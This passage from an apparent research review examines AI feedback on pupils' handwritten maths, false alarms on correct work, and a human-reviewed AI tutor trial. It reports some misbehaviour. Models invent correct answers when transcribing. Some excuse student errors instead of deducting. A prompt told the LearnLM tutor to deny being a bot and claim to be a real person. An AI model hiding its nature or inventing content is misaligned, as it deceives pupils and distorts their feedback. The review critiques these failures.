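Transcription provides a cleaner test, because a faithful copy of a page has to include its mistakes. *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) reports that 15 models transcribing several lines of handwritten maths often corrected errors instead of copying them. GPT-4o did this a lot, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, also found unsupported corrections in several models. Their benchmark draws on more than 6,000 students' maths answer sheets, and its reference transcripts keep the students' errors, such as miscopied numbers. If a feedback system transcribes the page first, the mistake can disappear before the system looks for it.

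Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, compared how three models and human instructors marked photographs of university students' work. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. Misreading caused 87% of its errors, and it gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld earned credit. From one sideways photo, it transcribed a correct answer that the student hadn't written. Some of the invented text resembled the reference solution, so an answer key included in the prompt to help the model may also influence what it invents. The two GPT models in the study, however, erred about equally in both directions.

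*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that several models made almost no errors in marking perfect handwritten solutions but did clearly worse on imperfect ones. It concludes that reading handwriting is no longer the limiting factor. But a model that filled in illegible parts with the correct solution would also do very well on perfect solutions, so only imperfect ones can show whether it is reading the handwriting.

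One possible remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested this instruction on two small models, using English documents with scrambled or altered words. The instruction reduced the extra transcription errors by roughly 30–50%, but errors on undamaged text rose slightly. The effect may differ for handwritten algebra, but the inventory prompt also only partly fixed the problem with the particle drawings.

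### Judging whether the work is right

Questions about correctness were the hardest for the models in the DrawEduMath study. To test whether misreading the page fully explained this, the researchers added the teachers' descriptions to the prompt, after removing 262 images whose descriptions might have revealed whether the work was correct. The models judged correctness better with the descriptions, but they still did worse than they had on other kinds of question without them.

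The models did nearly as well with descriptions they wrote themselves as with those written by teachers. This seems encouraging for anyone using an inventory-first prompt, but it also means that even a perfect inventory would leave many wrong judgements.

About half of the correctness questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pupil had put the decimal point in the right place. Some models scored close to 50% on these, which is what random guessing would achieve. Always answering that the pupil had done the step correctly would have scored 59%.

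Some models missed errors, others reported errors in correct work, and the pattern could change from one version of a model to the next. So a model that describes faulty work as if it were correct may still report errors in it. The wording of the question may contribute to this, because asking what errors a student makes implies that there are some.

*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement. Eighteen contributors drew 1,015 answers by hand to 300 questions in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. Sixteen models then judged whether each drawing was right, with a correct diagram for reference. GPT-5 did best, scoring 78.4%. Three non-experts scored 83.3% on a sample of 160 drawings. Their lead is modest and the sample is small, but teachers might do considerably better.

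Gemini 2.5 Flash came second among the models, with 77.7%. It accepted 19% of the wrong drawings and rejected 26% of the correct ones, so it did worse on correct work, the opposite of the pattern in DrawEduMath. This could be because a correct freehand drawing can look quite unlike the reference diagram, and a model that relies on resemblance will reject it. DrawEduMath's descriptive questions don't involve comparing a drawing with a reference diagram.

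Prompting barely helped with these drawings. When Su and colleagues listed the marking criteria in the prompt, the accuracy of three models changed by a point or less, and one got worse. Telling the models to compare the drawings step by step made all three worse. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 14% of the wrong drawings but rejected 35% of the correct ones.

### Newer models

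Models have become much better at solving school maths since 2025. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Croteau and Heffernan (2026) gave GPT-5.5 376 middle-school problems that can't be solved without an image. It got about 93% right, compared with about 88% for GPT-5.4, and some of the remaining failures came from faults in the test itself. But a model can solve a problem without being able to read a pupil's failed attempt at it. The DrawEduMath researchers suspect this is partly because developers train models mostly on correct mathematics.

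The closest current test of marking is Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), in which models apply rubrics to undergraduates' handwritten mathematics and computer science. On 19 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 91.3%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 90.5% and Claude Haiku 5.5 with 89.8%. The score averages the share of real errors that a model catches and the share of unwarranted deductions that it avoids, so a model that never deducted a mark would score 50%.

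All of the top ten models on SAGE missed real errors more often than they penalised correct work. Claude Opus 5.5's two failure rates add up to 17.4%, so it must have missed between 9% and 17% of the errors. That is much better than chance, but SAGE covers older students and different material, and it doesn't measure how accurately a model describes a page, so it can't show whether the gap in DrawEduMath has closed.

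Vals AI also added a sentence to the prompt telling five models to deduct whenever a rubric item applied and not to give students the benefit of the doubt. This changed scores by up to 4.5 points, more than the spread of the top five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained the most, and the share of errors it caught rose by 11 percentage points. In linear algebra, it had already mentioned most of the errors it didn't deduct for, but had excused them as typos or minor ambiguities. Kimi K3 barely changed, and Vals AI suggests that it doesn't detect the errors it misses. A stricter prompt works on a model that is too forgiving, but a school would have to read the model's explanations to know whether it is excusing errors or failing to detect them.

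### What an average figure hides

Suppose a school tests the invented model that scores 84% on correct work and 77% on faulty work. Its descriptions are 82.6% accurate for a pupil who makes a mistake on two pages in ten, and 78.4% accurate for a pupil who makes a mistake on eight in ten. If the school combines the results for both pupils, it sees 80.5% accuracy and has no reason to suspect a difference.

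The difference grows when a comment depends on several details. If it depends on five, and the model's errors are independent, the model will get all five right 42% of the time for correct work and 27% for faulty work.

A common check for unfairness is to compare pupils who are equally good at the subject but differ in something else, such as first language. This can reveal ordinary construct-irrelevant variance, but it would miss an error that depends on attainment itself. To find such an error, a school or supplier has to report accuracy separately for correct and faulty work. The DrawEduMath study reported it this way for pages, not for individual pupils, and strong pupils make mistakes too. Still, weaker pupils probably get the worse descriptions more often, because more of their pages contain mistakes. Pupils who work on paper may also be at a disadvantage, because the models did better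 on the clean digital copies.

Levine and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Flash accurate enough for practice problems, where quick feedback is worth an occasional error, as long as students know that the feedback may be wrong. That is reasonable for university students whose feedback is based on a detailed rubric. The warning is less useful to a ten-year-old who has made a mistake and is told that the work looks fine.

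If a teacher can't review every comment, the ones on faulty work deserve priority, but the model doesn't reliably identify which work is faulty. For problems with a definite answer, pupils could type in their answers, and an ordinary program could check them and send the teacher the pages with wrong answers. This would miss pages where faulty working leads to the right answer.

Levine and colleagues also suggest showing pupils a transcription of their work before they submit it. Pupils may not know whether 12 squares is the right number, but they can usually confirm that they drew 12 and not 9.

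## Correct answers marked as wrong

A false alarm is feedback that treats correct work as wrong, as when comments on science drawings asked for arrows that were already there. Three studies of AI feedback, in statistics, physics and university mathematics, all found false alarms. Usually the model lacked information about what the course allowed, or it had a sample answer and failed to recognise a different correct one. Stating the course's assumptions in the prompt probably prevents many false alarms, but there is little evidence that prompting prevents the rest. False alarms also matter more in a strong class, where most answers are correct and even a low error rate can make a large share of the criticism wrong.

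### Three studies and their error rates

The largest count comes from LMU Munich, where 70 students in an introductory statistics course took a mock exam in January 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a comment on each answer, using the question, the lecturers' solution and the marking guidelines. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 comments. They counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-semester student, even a single mistranslated word, and found at least one error in 167 comments.

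Of those 167 comments, 137 were on the 1,238 incorrect answers, an error rate of 11.1%, and 30 were on the 1,151 correct ones, an error rate of 2.6%.

The 2.6% can include comments that accept a correct answer but explain it badly, so it isn't the false-alarm rate. GPT-4 may also have decided which answers were labelled correct. *Beyond Correctness*, a follow-up paper by Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), mentions that GPT-4 awarded the marks as well as writing the comments. If the answers were sorted by those marks, every correct answer that GPT-4 marked wrong is in the incorrect group, and the false alarms are hidden among the 137.

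The counts for individual questions give a rough idea of the real false-alarm rate. Ten comments rejected a correct answer because of its units. Another 34 were based on the wrong data table, and at least some of these faulted the student for using the right one. The rate is just under 1% if only the first ten are counted and nearly 4% if all 44 are.

The physics study has a higher error rate and a much smaller sample. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, built a practice tool for the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. For each problem, GPT-4o received an expert's list of the concepts, assumptions and formulas that a good solution should contain. Students submitted a solution, got a short comment, revised their work and got a second comment. Two people checked the feedback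 in 64 cases from 38 students. It was right in 51 cases and contained an error in physics or mathematics in 13. In two of those 13, the feedback marked correct work as wrong. If any of the 64 solutions were incorrect, the rate of such false alarms among correct solutions must be higher than 2 in 64.

In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) tested their tool for criticising proofs by first-year students at Imperial College London. They ran it on the course's model solutions to find out whether it would criticise work that didn't deserve it.

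| Study | Model | Task | Sample | Feedback with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mock statistics exam | 2,389 comments, 70 students | 7.0% |
| Maus and colleagues | GPT-4o | Physics competition problems | 64 cases, 38 students | 20.3% |
| Gohr and colleagues | o4-mini | Model solutions to first-year proofs | A set of course exercises | No overall rate, but mostly sound |

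The physics problems needed several steps of reasoning, the statistics exam included multiple-choice questions, and the two teams defined errors differently, so the percentages don't show that physics is three times as hard to comment on as statistics. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. The causes of the false alarms are more likely than their rates to carry over to newer models.

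### What caused the false alarms

Most of the doubtful objections in the proof study arose because the tool had only the exercise, whereas a lecturer would also know what the class had already proved. One objection was about whether a solution could use prime factorisation to describe a greatest common divisor. Others were about whether an earlier result was available, or about the numbering of the Peano axioms, the basic rules from which the course builds the natural numbers.

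Gohr and colleagues found these objections "largely avoidable" when the prompt states what students may assume. This is the best evidence from the three studies that a better prompt prevents false alarms, although the paper gives no counts of objections with and without the extra context. Someone also has to write that context for each course and keep it up to date.

Some of the criticism was justified. Two of the model solutions proved the wrong statement and another contained a calculation mistake, so a lecturer who assumed the model solutions were perfect would have overcounted the false alarms. What counts as correct can also depend on the course. In a separate test, a proof for a beginners' class relied on Dirichlet's theorem, a deep result about prime numbers. The proof is valid, but o4-mini and GPT-5 reasonably flagged it for using a theorem that such a course wouldn't allow. People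 also disagree about rigour. When two experts independently marked 65 solutions to the Imperial exercises, they gave the same mark out of 5 only 32% of the time.

Unconventional but valid answers are harder to handle because the guidance in the prompt can cause the error. One question in the Munich exam asked students to interpret a coefficient of 0.3021 that linked household income to holiday spending. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of income went with 0.3021 euros more spending. The feedback marked this wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, the wording in the lecturers' solution.

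In physics, a student may point the axes of a coordinate system in any direction, as long as the equations match. Two students chose unusual directions, and the AI feedback called their correct approaches wrong. One student replied that the y-axis was parallel to the electric field. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a study of AI marking in engineering, attributed 13.2% of the grading mistakes to valid methods that the question writers hadn't anticipated.

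Giving the model the right answer is the standard way to stop it from inventing things, but it can also cause false alarms. Maus and colleagues suggest adding more solution paths to the expert's list, or first checking whether a student's approach matches the list and ignoring the list if it doesn't. They haven't tested either idea, and they expect the second to lead to more errors of other kinds.

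A better model may help more than a better prompt. Gohr and colleagues asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Their sample answer uses a neat trick:

1. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6.
2. There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of those two groups is infinite.
3. If infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1, add 5 to each of them. If infinitely many leave a remainder of 5, add 7 to each. The sums are all multiples of 6.

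The proof doesn't settle which group is infinite, and it doesn't need to, but GPT-4.1 called this step unjustified. It suggested using the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3, although the only such prime is 3 itself. With the same workflow, o4-mini and GPT-5 accepted the proof, even though o4-mini had prepared a mark scheme that expected a different method. The prompt had told every model not to be "overly critical of good solutions with superficial errors", but GPT-4.1 still made this mistake. This is only one proof, but it suggests that telling a model to be fair doesn't help much unless it understands the mathematics.

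In several cases in Munich, GPT-4 marked correct answers as wrong because it overlooked a fallback value given in the exam. Exams often provide such a value so that a student who fails part (a) can still attempt part (b). Suppose the correct variance in part (a) is 6.25, but the exam tells students who couldn't find it to continue with 9. Those students should get a standard deviation of 3 in part (b) instead of 2.5, and both answers deserve full marks. Listing both results in the sample solution would probably prevent this error, but the study didn't test that.

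A prompt that asks for criticism can lead a model to criticize correct work. Gohr and colleagues described only one comment on the model solutions as clearly unhelpful, a complaint that a solution hadn't treated infinity as a number, which no beginners' course would expect. However, a student can ask for criticism without meaning to. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of structural engineering problems for AI models, includes a simulated student who submits a complete, correct solution and asks where the mistake is. A model that then reports a mistake may be going along with the student, or it may doubt correct work whatever the student asks. *TrussTutor-Bench* points out that the score on this test can't separate the two.

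Asking a model to take more care can make this problem worse, as the step-by-step instruction did with SketchJudge's freehand diagrams. Ippisch and colleagues in Munich compared prompts, but they recorded which types of advice the feedback contained, not whether it was right, so their results don't show whether better prompts reduce these errors. With GPT-4o, 78% of comments told students how to monitor their own learning when the prompt was more careful, up from 0%. This is a real improvement, but a comment can include such advice and still reject a correct answer.

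### Why strong classes get a larger share

In a hypothetical class, 80% of answers are correct. The model flags 5% of the correct answers as wrong and 90% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct, and the model wrongly flags 40 of them. The other 200 are incorrect, and the model flags 180 of them. Of the 220 flagged answers, 40, or about 18%, are actually correct.

More generally, if *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of correct answers that the model flags and *d* the share of incorrect answers that it flags, then

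share of flags that are false alarms = *cf* / (*cf* + (1 − *c*)*d*)

The table keeps the model the same and changes only the class. The numbers are per 1,000 answers.

| Correct answers | False alarms | Real mistakes flagged | Share of flags that are false | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 360 | 8% | 40 |
| 80% | 40 | 180 | 18% | 20 |
| 90% | 45 | 90 | 33% | 10 |
| 96% | 48 | 36 | 57% | 4 |

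The number of false alarms rises only from 30 to 48, but their share of all flags rises steeply because there are far fewer real mistakes to flag. In the strongest class, a flagged answer is more likely to be right than wrong. To bring the share back down to 18% for that class, a developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to a single student over a year. A student who is right 60% of the time has good reason to believe the model's criticism, but one who is right 96% of the time would do better to check it first, and might reasonably stop reading it. The example assumes that the model's error rates are the same in every class, which may not be true. Strong students may use more unusual methods, for instance, which would make false alarms about their work even more common.

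The share of flags that are false can also rise while the number of false flags falls. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for faults in scientific papers on papers without planted errors. For machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's clearly false flags from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the clearly false share rose from 9% to 13%. A supplier can therefore make the same change look like progress or decline by reporting only one of these figures.

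A teacher can remove some false alarms without reading every comment, because false alarms tend to cluster in a few questions. Two of the 38 questions in Munich produced at least 64 of the 167 faulty comments, while 13 questions produced none. Before releasing a question, a lecturer could test the model on a few correct answers written in different ways. This would very likely have exposed the problem with 30 cents, since it affected ten students. Such testing is less promising for the physics problems, where nobody can list every sensible choice of axes in advance.

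### Whether students notice

Herklotz and colleagues expect students to recognise technical slips, such as rejecting 0.30 euros in favour of 30 cents, and worry more about convincing but wrong explanations. This is plausible, although a student who was already unsure might believe the rejection. The researchers didn't test whether students noticed these errors. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who had used the platform rated its comments as useful, but they could have done so whether they overlooked the errors or dismissed them as unimportant.

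The physics students rated how correct the feedback seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. To avoid counting anyone twice, Maus and colleagues compared ratings for only the most popular problem. The 27 students who had received correct feedback gave it an average of 4.3, and the 9 who had received faulty feedback gave it 4.0. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

One group had only nine students, so this is weak evidence that students can't tell the difference. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true gap between about 0.4 points in favour of the faulty feedback and 1 point in favour of the correct feedback (95% range). But an average of 4.0 for feedback that contained errors is still worrying, particularly from teenagers who enter physics competitions.

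Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. Both complaints the paper quotes about wrongly rejected work concern axes, so false alarms may be among the easier errors to notice. A student who has worked out an answer has a reason to argue when it is marked wrong. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), students reported reading feedback most closely when they had been sure of an answer that was marked wrong.

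Students have another reason to argue when marks are at stake. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who asked for their points back after the tool missed faint writing or work at the edge of a screenshot. The teacher was surprised that they challenged the AI far more readily than they would challenge a person. That's encouraging, but students have less reason to dispute a homework comment that carries no marks.

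### Which kind of mistake does more harm

The most detailed evidence on how each kind of mistake affects learning predates feedback from large language models. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Students explained in plain English what a few lines of code did. A simple statistical program marked each explanation right or wrong based on the words it contained, with about 87% accuracy. Students then saw some example answers.

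The researchers gave practice questions to 36 students in an online survey and 29 in interviews. To make sure students saw enough marking errors, the system always marked two questions right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. The students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions. The table gives the chance of getting the altered question right, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as the student's confidence and the question.

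| Practice answer and mark | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong, marked right | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Correct, marked right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Correct, marked wrong | 36.3% | 61.7% |

Marking a wrong answer right did harm in both settings. False alarms, where a correct answer was marked wrong, did harm only in the survey, but the drop there was the largest in the table, at about 31 percentage points compared with 21 for wrong answers marked right. This result is uncertain because the survey produced only 19 false alarms. Six of the 19 students' later answers were correct.

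Li and colleagues still consider wrong answers marked right the more serious problem. Students who were told that a wrong answer was right usually carried the misunderstanding forward. In 55 of the 91 cases where the later answer was also wrong, it contained the same mistake or more mistakes. After correct answers were marked wrong, 22 of the 23 wrong later answers still showed that the student understood the code. Most of these students lost the mark because they reworded their explanation until it was too vague.

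Students also find it much harder to detect a wrong answer marked right than a correct answer marked wrong. In the survey, they reported 2 of the 52 wrong answers marked right and 10 of the 19 correct answers marked wrong. They probably noticed more of both, because 17 of the 36 students admitted that they hadn't reported every mistake they saw. In the interviews, where students had to discuss each answer, they recognised 32% of the wrong answers marked right and 78% of the correct answers marked wrong.

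Noticing a false alarm made no clear difference to students' later results. Li and colleagues suspect that the interviews protected students by making them explain why they thought an answer was right. If so, asking students to explain their answers may help more than warning them that the AI makes mistakes. Students who expected lower grades also judged their own answers slightly more accurately. Strong students may be overconfident, so a school can't rely on them to catch the errors.

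Complaints give teachers a misleading picture of the balance between harsh and lenient errors, because students rarely object to points they didn't earn, as *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The instructors in Illinois had tuned their program to avoid marking correct answers as wrong, the error students resented. Li and colleagues recommend the opposite for homework, accepting more of these false alarms to miss fewer mistakes.

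This seems right for a class that makes a lot of mistakes, but it's less convincing for a strong class. In the invented class with 60% correct answers, the model produces 30 false alarms and misses 40 mistakes. In the class with 96%, it produces 48 false alarms and misses 4 mistakes, so the missed mistakes would do as much total harm as the false alarms only if each one did 12 times as much. The Illinois results don't suggest a ratio that large.

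### Whether students change correct work

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is that a student replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A brief search found no study that measures how often this happens after AI feedback. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that written AI feedback more than doubled the odds that a student would eventually solve a problem, and *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared how well different kinds of feedback helped students correct their answers. Both analysed only answers that were wrong at first, which is reasonable for measuring improvement but means that neither could detect students changing correct answers to wrong ones.

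Students don't accept every comment. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites an earlier study of academic writing in which students didn't know who had written each comment. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of the instructors'. They may have filtered out bad advice, but the rejection rates alone don't show whether they rejected the right comments.

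The Illinois study comes closest to direct evidence, although it tested students on a new question instead of letting them revise the old one. One student had correctly specified that the code took its input "from list x". After this correct answer was marked wrong, the student read the example answers, decided that the phrase was unnecessary and left out the equivalent detail on the later question. The student still understood the code, but the later answer was wrong because the course required students to name the input.

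Platforms that save each version of an answer already hold most of the data needed to count such cases. A teacher would have to mark the first versions of a sample of flagged answers without seeing the AI's comments, then check whether and how students changed the correct ones.

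## An AI tutor whose every message a person approves

In 2025, Google and Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform, tested an AI tutor in five UK secondary schools. Experienced tutors read every message the AI drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that these pupils did at least as well as pupils who chatted with a human tutor working alone. This result supports combining a tutor with a model, but the trial can't show whether the review was necessary, because no pupil received the model's messages unreviewed.

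### From a wrong answer to a message

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who already used Eedi for an hour a week in maths lessons. Each question on Eedi has four options, and Eedi has matched every wrong option to a common misconception. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received help.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to live chat. At the start of each chat session, the platform randomly assigned the pupil to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, chatted with pupils themselves in some sessions and reviewed LearnLM's drafts in others. The chat window looked the same in both kinds of session.

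In one reviewed session, a pupil was working out the chance that it wouldn't snow. A message in such a session went through these steps:

1. The platform alerted the tutors on call, and one of them opened a session, which the platform assigned to LearnLM.
2. The platform assembled a prompt with the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the misconception. It added the pupil's year group and predicted score, and told LearnLM to ask one short question at a time and never give the answer.
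3. LearnLM drafted a message. The pupil had just switched to option C, and the draft gave the value of C as 0.3 and asked whether snow and no snow were equally likely.
4. The tutor checked the draft. Option C was actually 0.5, so the tutor corrected the number and asked instead what the chances of snow and no snow must add up to.
5. The pupil saw only the tutor's version. When the pupil replied, LearnLM drafted the next message.

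LearnLM's task was much easier than commenting on drawings and handwriting, as other models had to do. It worked from text, and the platform had already marked the answer and identified the likely mistake. LearnLM's performance is therefore weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model would read and respond to a photographed page, even with a careful prompt.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The counts for the small edits in the table come from the paper's percentages, so they are approximate.

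| What the tutor did | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the draft unchanged | 2,691 | 74.4% |
| Changed 1 or 2 characters | 73 | 2.0% |
| Changed 3 to 10 characters | 91 | 2.5% |
| Changed more than 10 characters | 762 | 21.1% |

The first two rows add up to the 76.4% in the paper's summary. In the smallest edits, tutors nearly always removed or changed an emoji. A typical session had about eight turns, so if LearnLM wrote one draft per turn, the tutor changed about two of them. The pupils' results therefore reflect the work of both LearnLM and the tutors.

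Few edits corrected mistakes. The most common reason for editing was pacing, at 44.3%. LearnLM had been prompted to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking them after the pupil had understood. One tutor said pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest, so the tutor had to step in. In another session, LearnLM drafted a message asking a pupil to explain why their correct answer was right, and the tutor gave the explanation instead. Craig Barton, head of education at Eedi, writes in the company's *AI in Education #7* that the larger edits tended to come at the end of a conversation, when the tutor decided the pupil could go back to the lesson.

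Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. Tutors greeted pupils they had helped before, replaced "Nearly!" with "Not quite!" and cut emojis, which one tutor said pupils recognised as fake.

An appendix to the paper shows that tutors made 33.6% of their edits to improve "factual or contextual clarity". This was the second most common reason for editing, although the main text presents pacing and tone as the two main ones. These edits affected about 311 messages, or nearly 9% of everything LearnLM drafted. In one, the draft asked a pupil what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. The draft contained nothing false, but the tutor's question is much easier for a confused 13-year-old to answer.

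A better prompt could have prevented some of this work. The prompt had asked for "a creative variety of emojis", which the tutors then spent some of their time removing. LearnLM couldn't greet a returning pupil because it had no information about earlier sessions, which would also be easy to fix.

Pacing is harder. The prompt told LearnLM to let pupils go if they asked. If a pupil seemed to know the answer already, LearnLM could send them back to the lesson or ask more questions in case they had guessed. The right choice depended on whether the pupil had guessed and how much patience they had left, which LearnLM had to infer from a few typed words. A stricter rule, such as a limit of one follow-up question, would probably have made many of these edits unnecessary, though it would have missed some lucky guesses.

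### Five errors, or more

The paper reports five factual errors and no harmful content, and gives the error rate as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. That rate is a lower bound because, according to the appendix, tutors flagged errors while sorting the edits by purpose, so they reviewed only the 926 drafts that someone had changed. The count excludes any errors in drafts that tutors approved unchanged.

The true number of errors is probably still small. If the tutors caught half of all errors during the trial, LearnLM made about ten. An error rate of 1% of all drafts would mean 36 errors, of which the tutors would have missed 31. Reviewers do tend to accept a machine's drafts too readily, but experienced maths teachers would be unlikely to miss that many.

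Most of the five errors were mistakes about what was in front of the pupil, as in the session about snow. Another draft gave option D as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and a third mentioned three numbers, which the tutor changed to two. These look like grounding errors, though there was no picture to misread. In a fourth draft, LearnLM said the pupil had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. The fifth had a Chinese word for triangle in the middle of an English sentence.

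*Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a commentary by the British assessment company No More Marking, points out that the tutors removed these errors, so the trial can't show how they would have affected pupils. It calculates that a pupil who received 50 messages in every maths lesson would see about 12 errors a year at the reported rate. The pupils in the trial used the chat far less, with about 13 automatic sessions each in seven weeks. At eight drafts per session, that would mean less than one error a year. Unclear or badly timed messages would be much more common, since tutors edited about a quarter of all drafts.

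### What the pupils learned

The table gives success rates adjusted for how well each pupil did before the trial. The last column shows the difference in percentage points between LearnLM with review and a human tutor alone. It also shows the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' statistical model.

| Question after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with review | Difference |
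|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

The first two rows are weak evidence of lasting learning, because the pupils had just discussed the question or were still on the same topic. Questions on the next topic are a better test. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous topic got 69.0% of these right, and pupils with LearnLM came close to that.

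All three intervals include zero. For the next topic, the researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM with review was better than a human tutor alone. That's encouraging for a small first trial, but it doesn't establish that the model improved on the tutors. In its press announcement, Eedi described a collaboration that "measurably boosts student learning". This claim is fair when the comparison is with written hints, but less certain when it's with a human tutor.

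Part of the 5.5 points may also come from which pupils were counted. The researchers included only those who started the next topic on the same day, which happened after 328 of 467 sessions with LearnLM (70%) and 376 of 504 with a human tutor (75%). If sessions with LearnLM took longer, some slower pupils may have run out of time and been left out. However, the gap between the two percentages is small enough to be chance.

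The comparison with hints may be biased because pupils could cancel a chat before the tutor's first message, and the researchers counted those cases as hints. If impatient pupils cancelled more often, both kinds of tutoring look better than they should. This shouldn't affect the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, because pupils cancelled before they could have noticed any difference.

Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial for Eedi, thinks LearnLM did well on the next topic because it made pupils explain their reasoning, while the human tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. According to Barton, one tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time. But Groot also told The 74 that conversations with LearnLM were longer on average (*AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*), so the extra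 time may have helped as much as the questions.

In the same article, Groot attributes LearnLM's success to detailed information about what pupils had covered in the previous 20 weeks. The prompt published with the trial doesn't fit this explanation well, because its worked example contains a year group, a predicted score and the current question, but no history of topics.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports another randomised trial of review before release. Eleven teaching assistants commented on the essays of 354 economics students, with AI suggestions for half of the students on each assignment. The assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss each suggestion, and the software left the final comment box empty until they acted. Students whose comments were written with AI help produced clearly better revisions, by half a standard deviation, but did no better on a later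 test. At Eedi, by contrast, the model made no clear difference to the immediate task and may have helped on the next topic. The subjects and students differ too much for one trial to refute the other, but the economics result is a reason not to give much weight to the 5.5 points.

### What the review contributed

The Eedi trial can't show that AI can be reliable "on its own", because LearnLM never worked without a tutor's review. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary from a Stanford education research group, presents the results as a sign that it can. Tutors approved most of LearnLM's drafts, but the learning results come from conversations in which they had changed a quarter of the messages.

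It isn't clear whether the review helped or hurt learning. Tutors may have kept frustrated pupils working by ending the AI's questions before the pupils gave up. But if explaining their reasoning is what helped pupils on the next topic, tutors who cut the questions short may have removed some of the benefit. Comparing edited and unedited sessions wouldn't settle this, because tutors presumably stepped in more when a conversation was going badly. Researchers would have to let the AI's messages reach pupils without review in some randomly chosen sessions.

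The prompt would also need changes first. It told LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were "speaking to a real person". This is just about defensible when a tutor reads every message and pupils have heard beforehand that tutors might use AI, but it would be a lie if there were no tutor.

The quality of the reviewers probably matters too. Of the 17 tutors, 15 had taught for at least six years. Stanford SCALE also describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers a human tutor three suggested replies. Pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor had these suggestions, and up to 9 points more likely when the tutor was less experienced or had lower ratings. Less experienced tutors may therefore gain the most from AI drafts, but they may also be less likely to notice a bad one, which the Eedi trial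 didn't test.

### How many pupils one tutor can handle

Tutors in the trial liked the arrangement, and 14 of the 17 chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. The researchers couldn't measure how much time this saved during the trial because tutors switched between the two jobs within the same lesson. They therefore ran an informal simulation afterwards, in which six tutors did their usual work while six others played pupils. A new chat started every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or there was no activity for more than a minute.

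Tutors with LearnLM averaged 3.5 chats at once, compared with 2.3 for tutors working alone. But their chats took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so sessions per hour rose only 16%, from 35.4 to 41.2.

The researchers put the cost of a session at about £1.00 with a human tutor and £0.86 with LearnLM and a reviewer. Less than half a penny of that £0.86 pays for the model. At the rate pupils used the chat in the trial, each would have about 66 sessions in a 35-week school year. Human tutoring would then cost £65 per pupil, LearnLM with review £56, and LearnLM without review 24 pence. These figures include only the model and the tutors' time, and assume that tutors always work at full capacity. Even so, the difference in cost gives a company a reason to stop checking every message.

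Tutors might also check drafts less well when working at full capacity. With 41 sessions an hour and eight drafts in each, a tutor has about 11 seconds per draft to read the pupil's reply, check the draft and fix it. Nobody has measured how many errors tutors catch at that speed.

### Trials with less supervision

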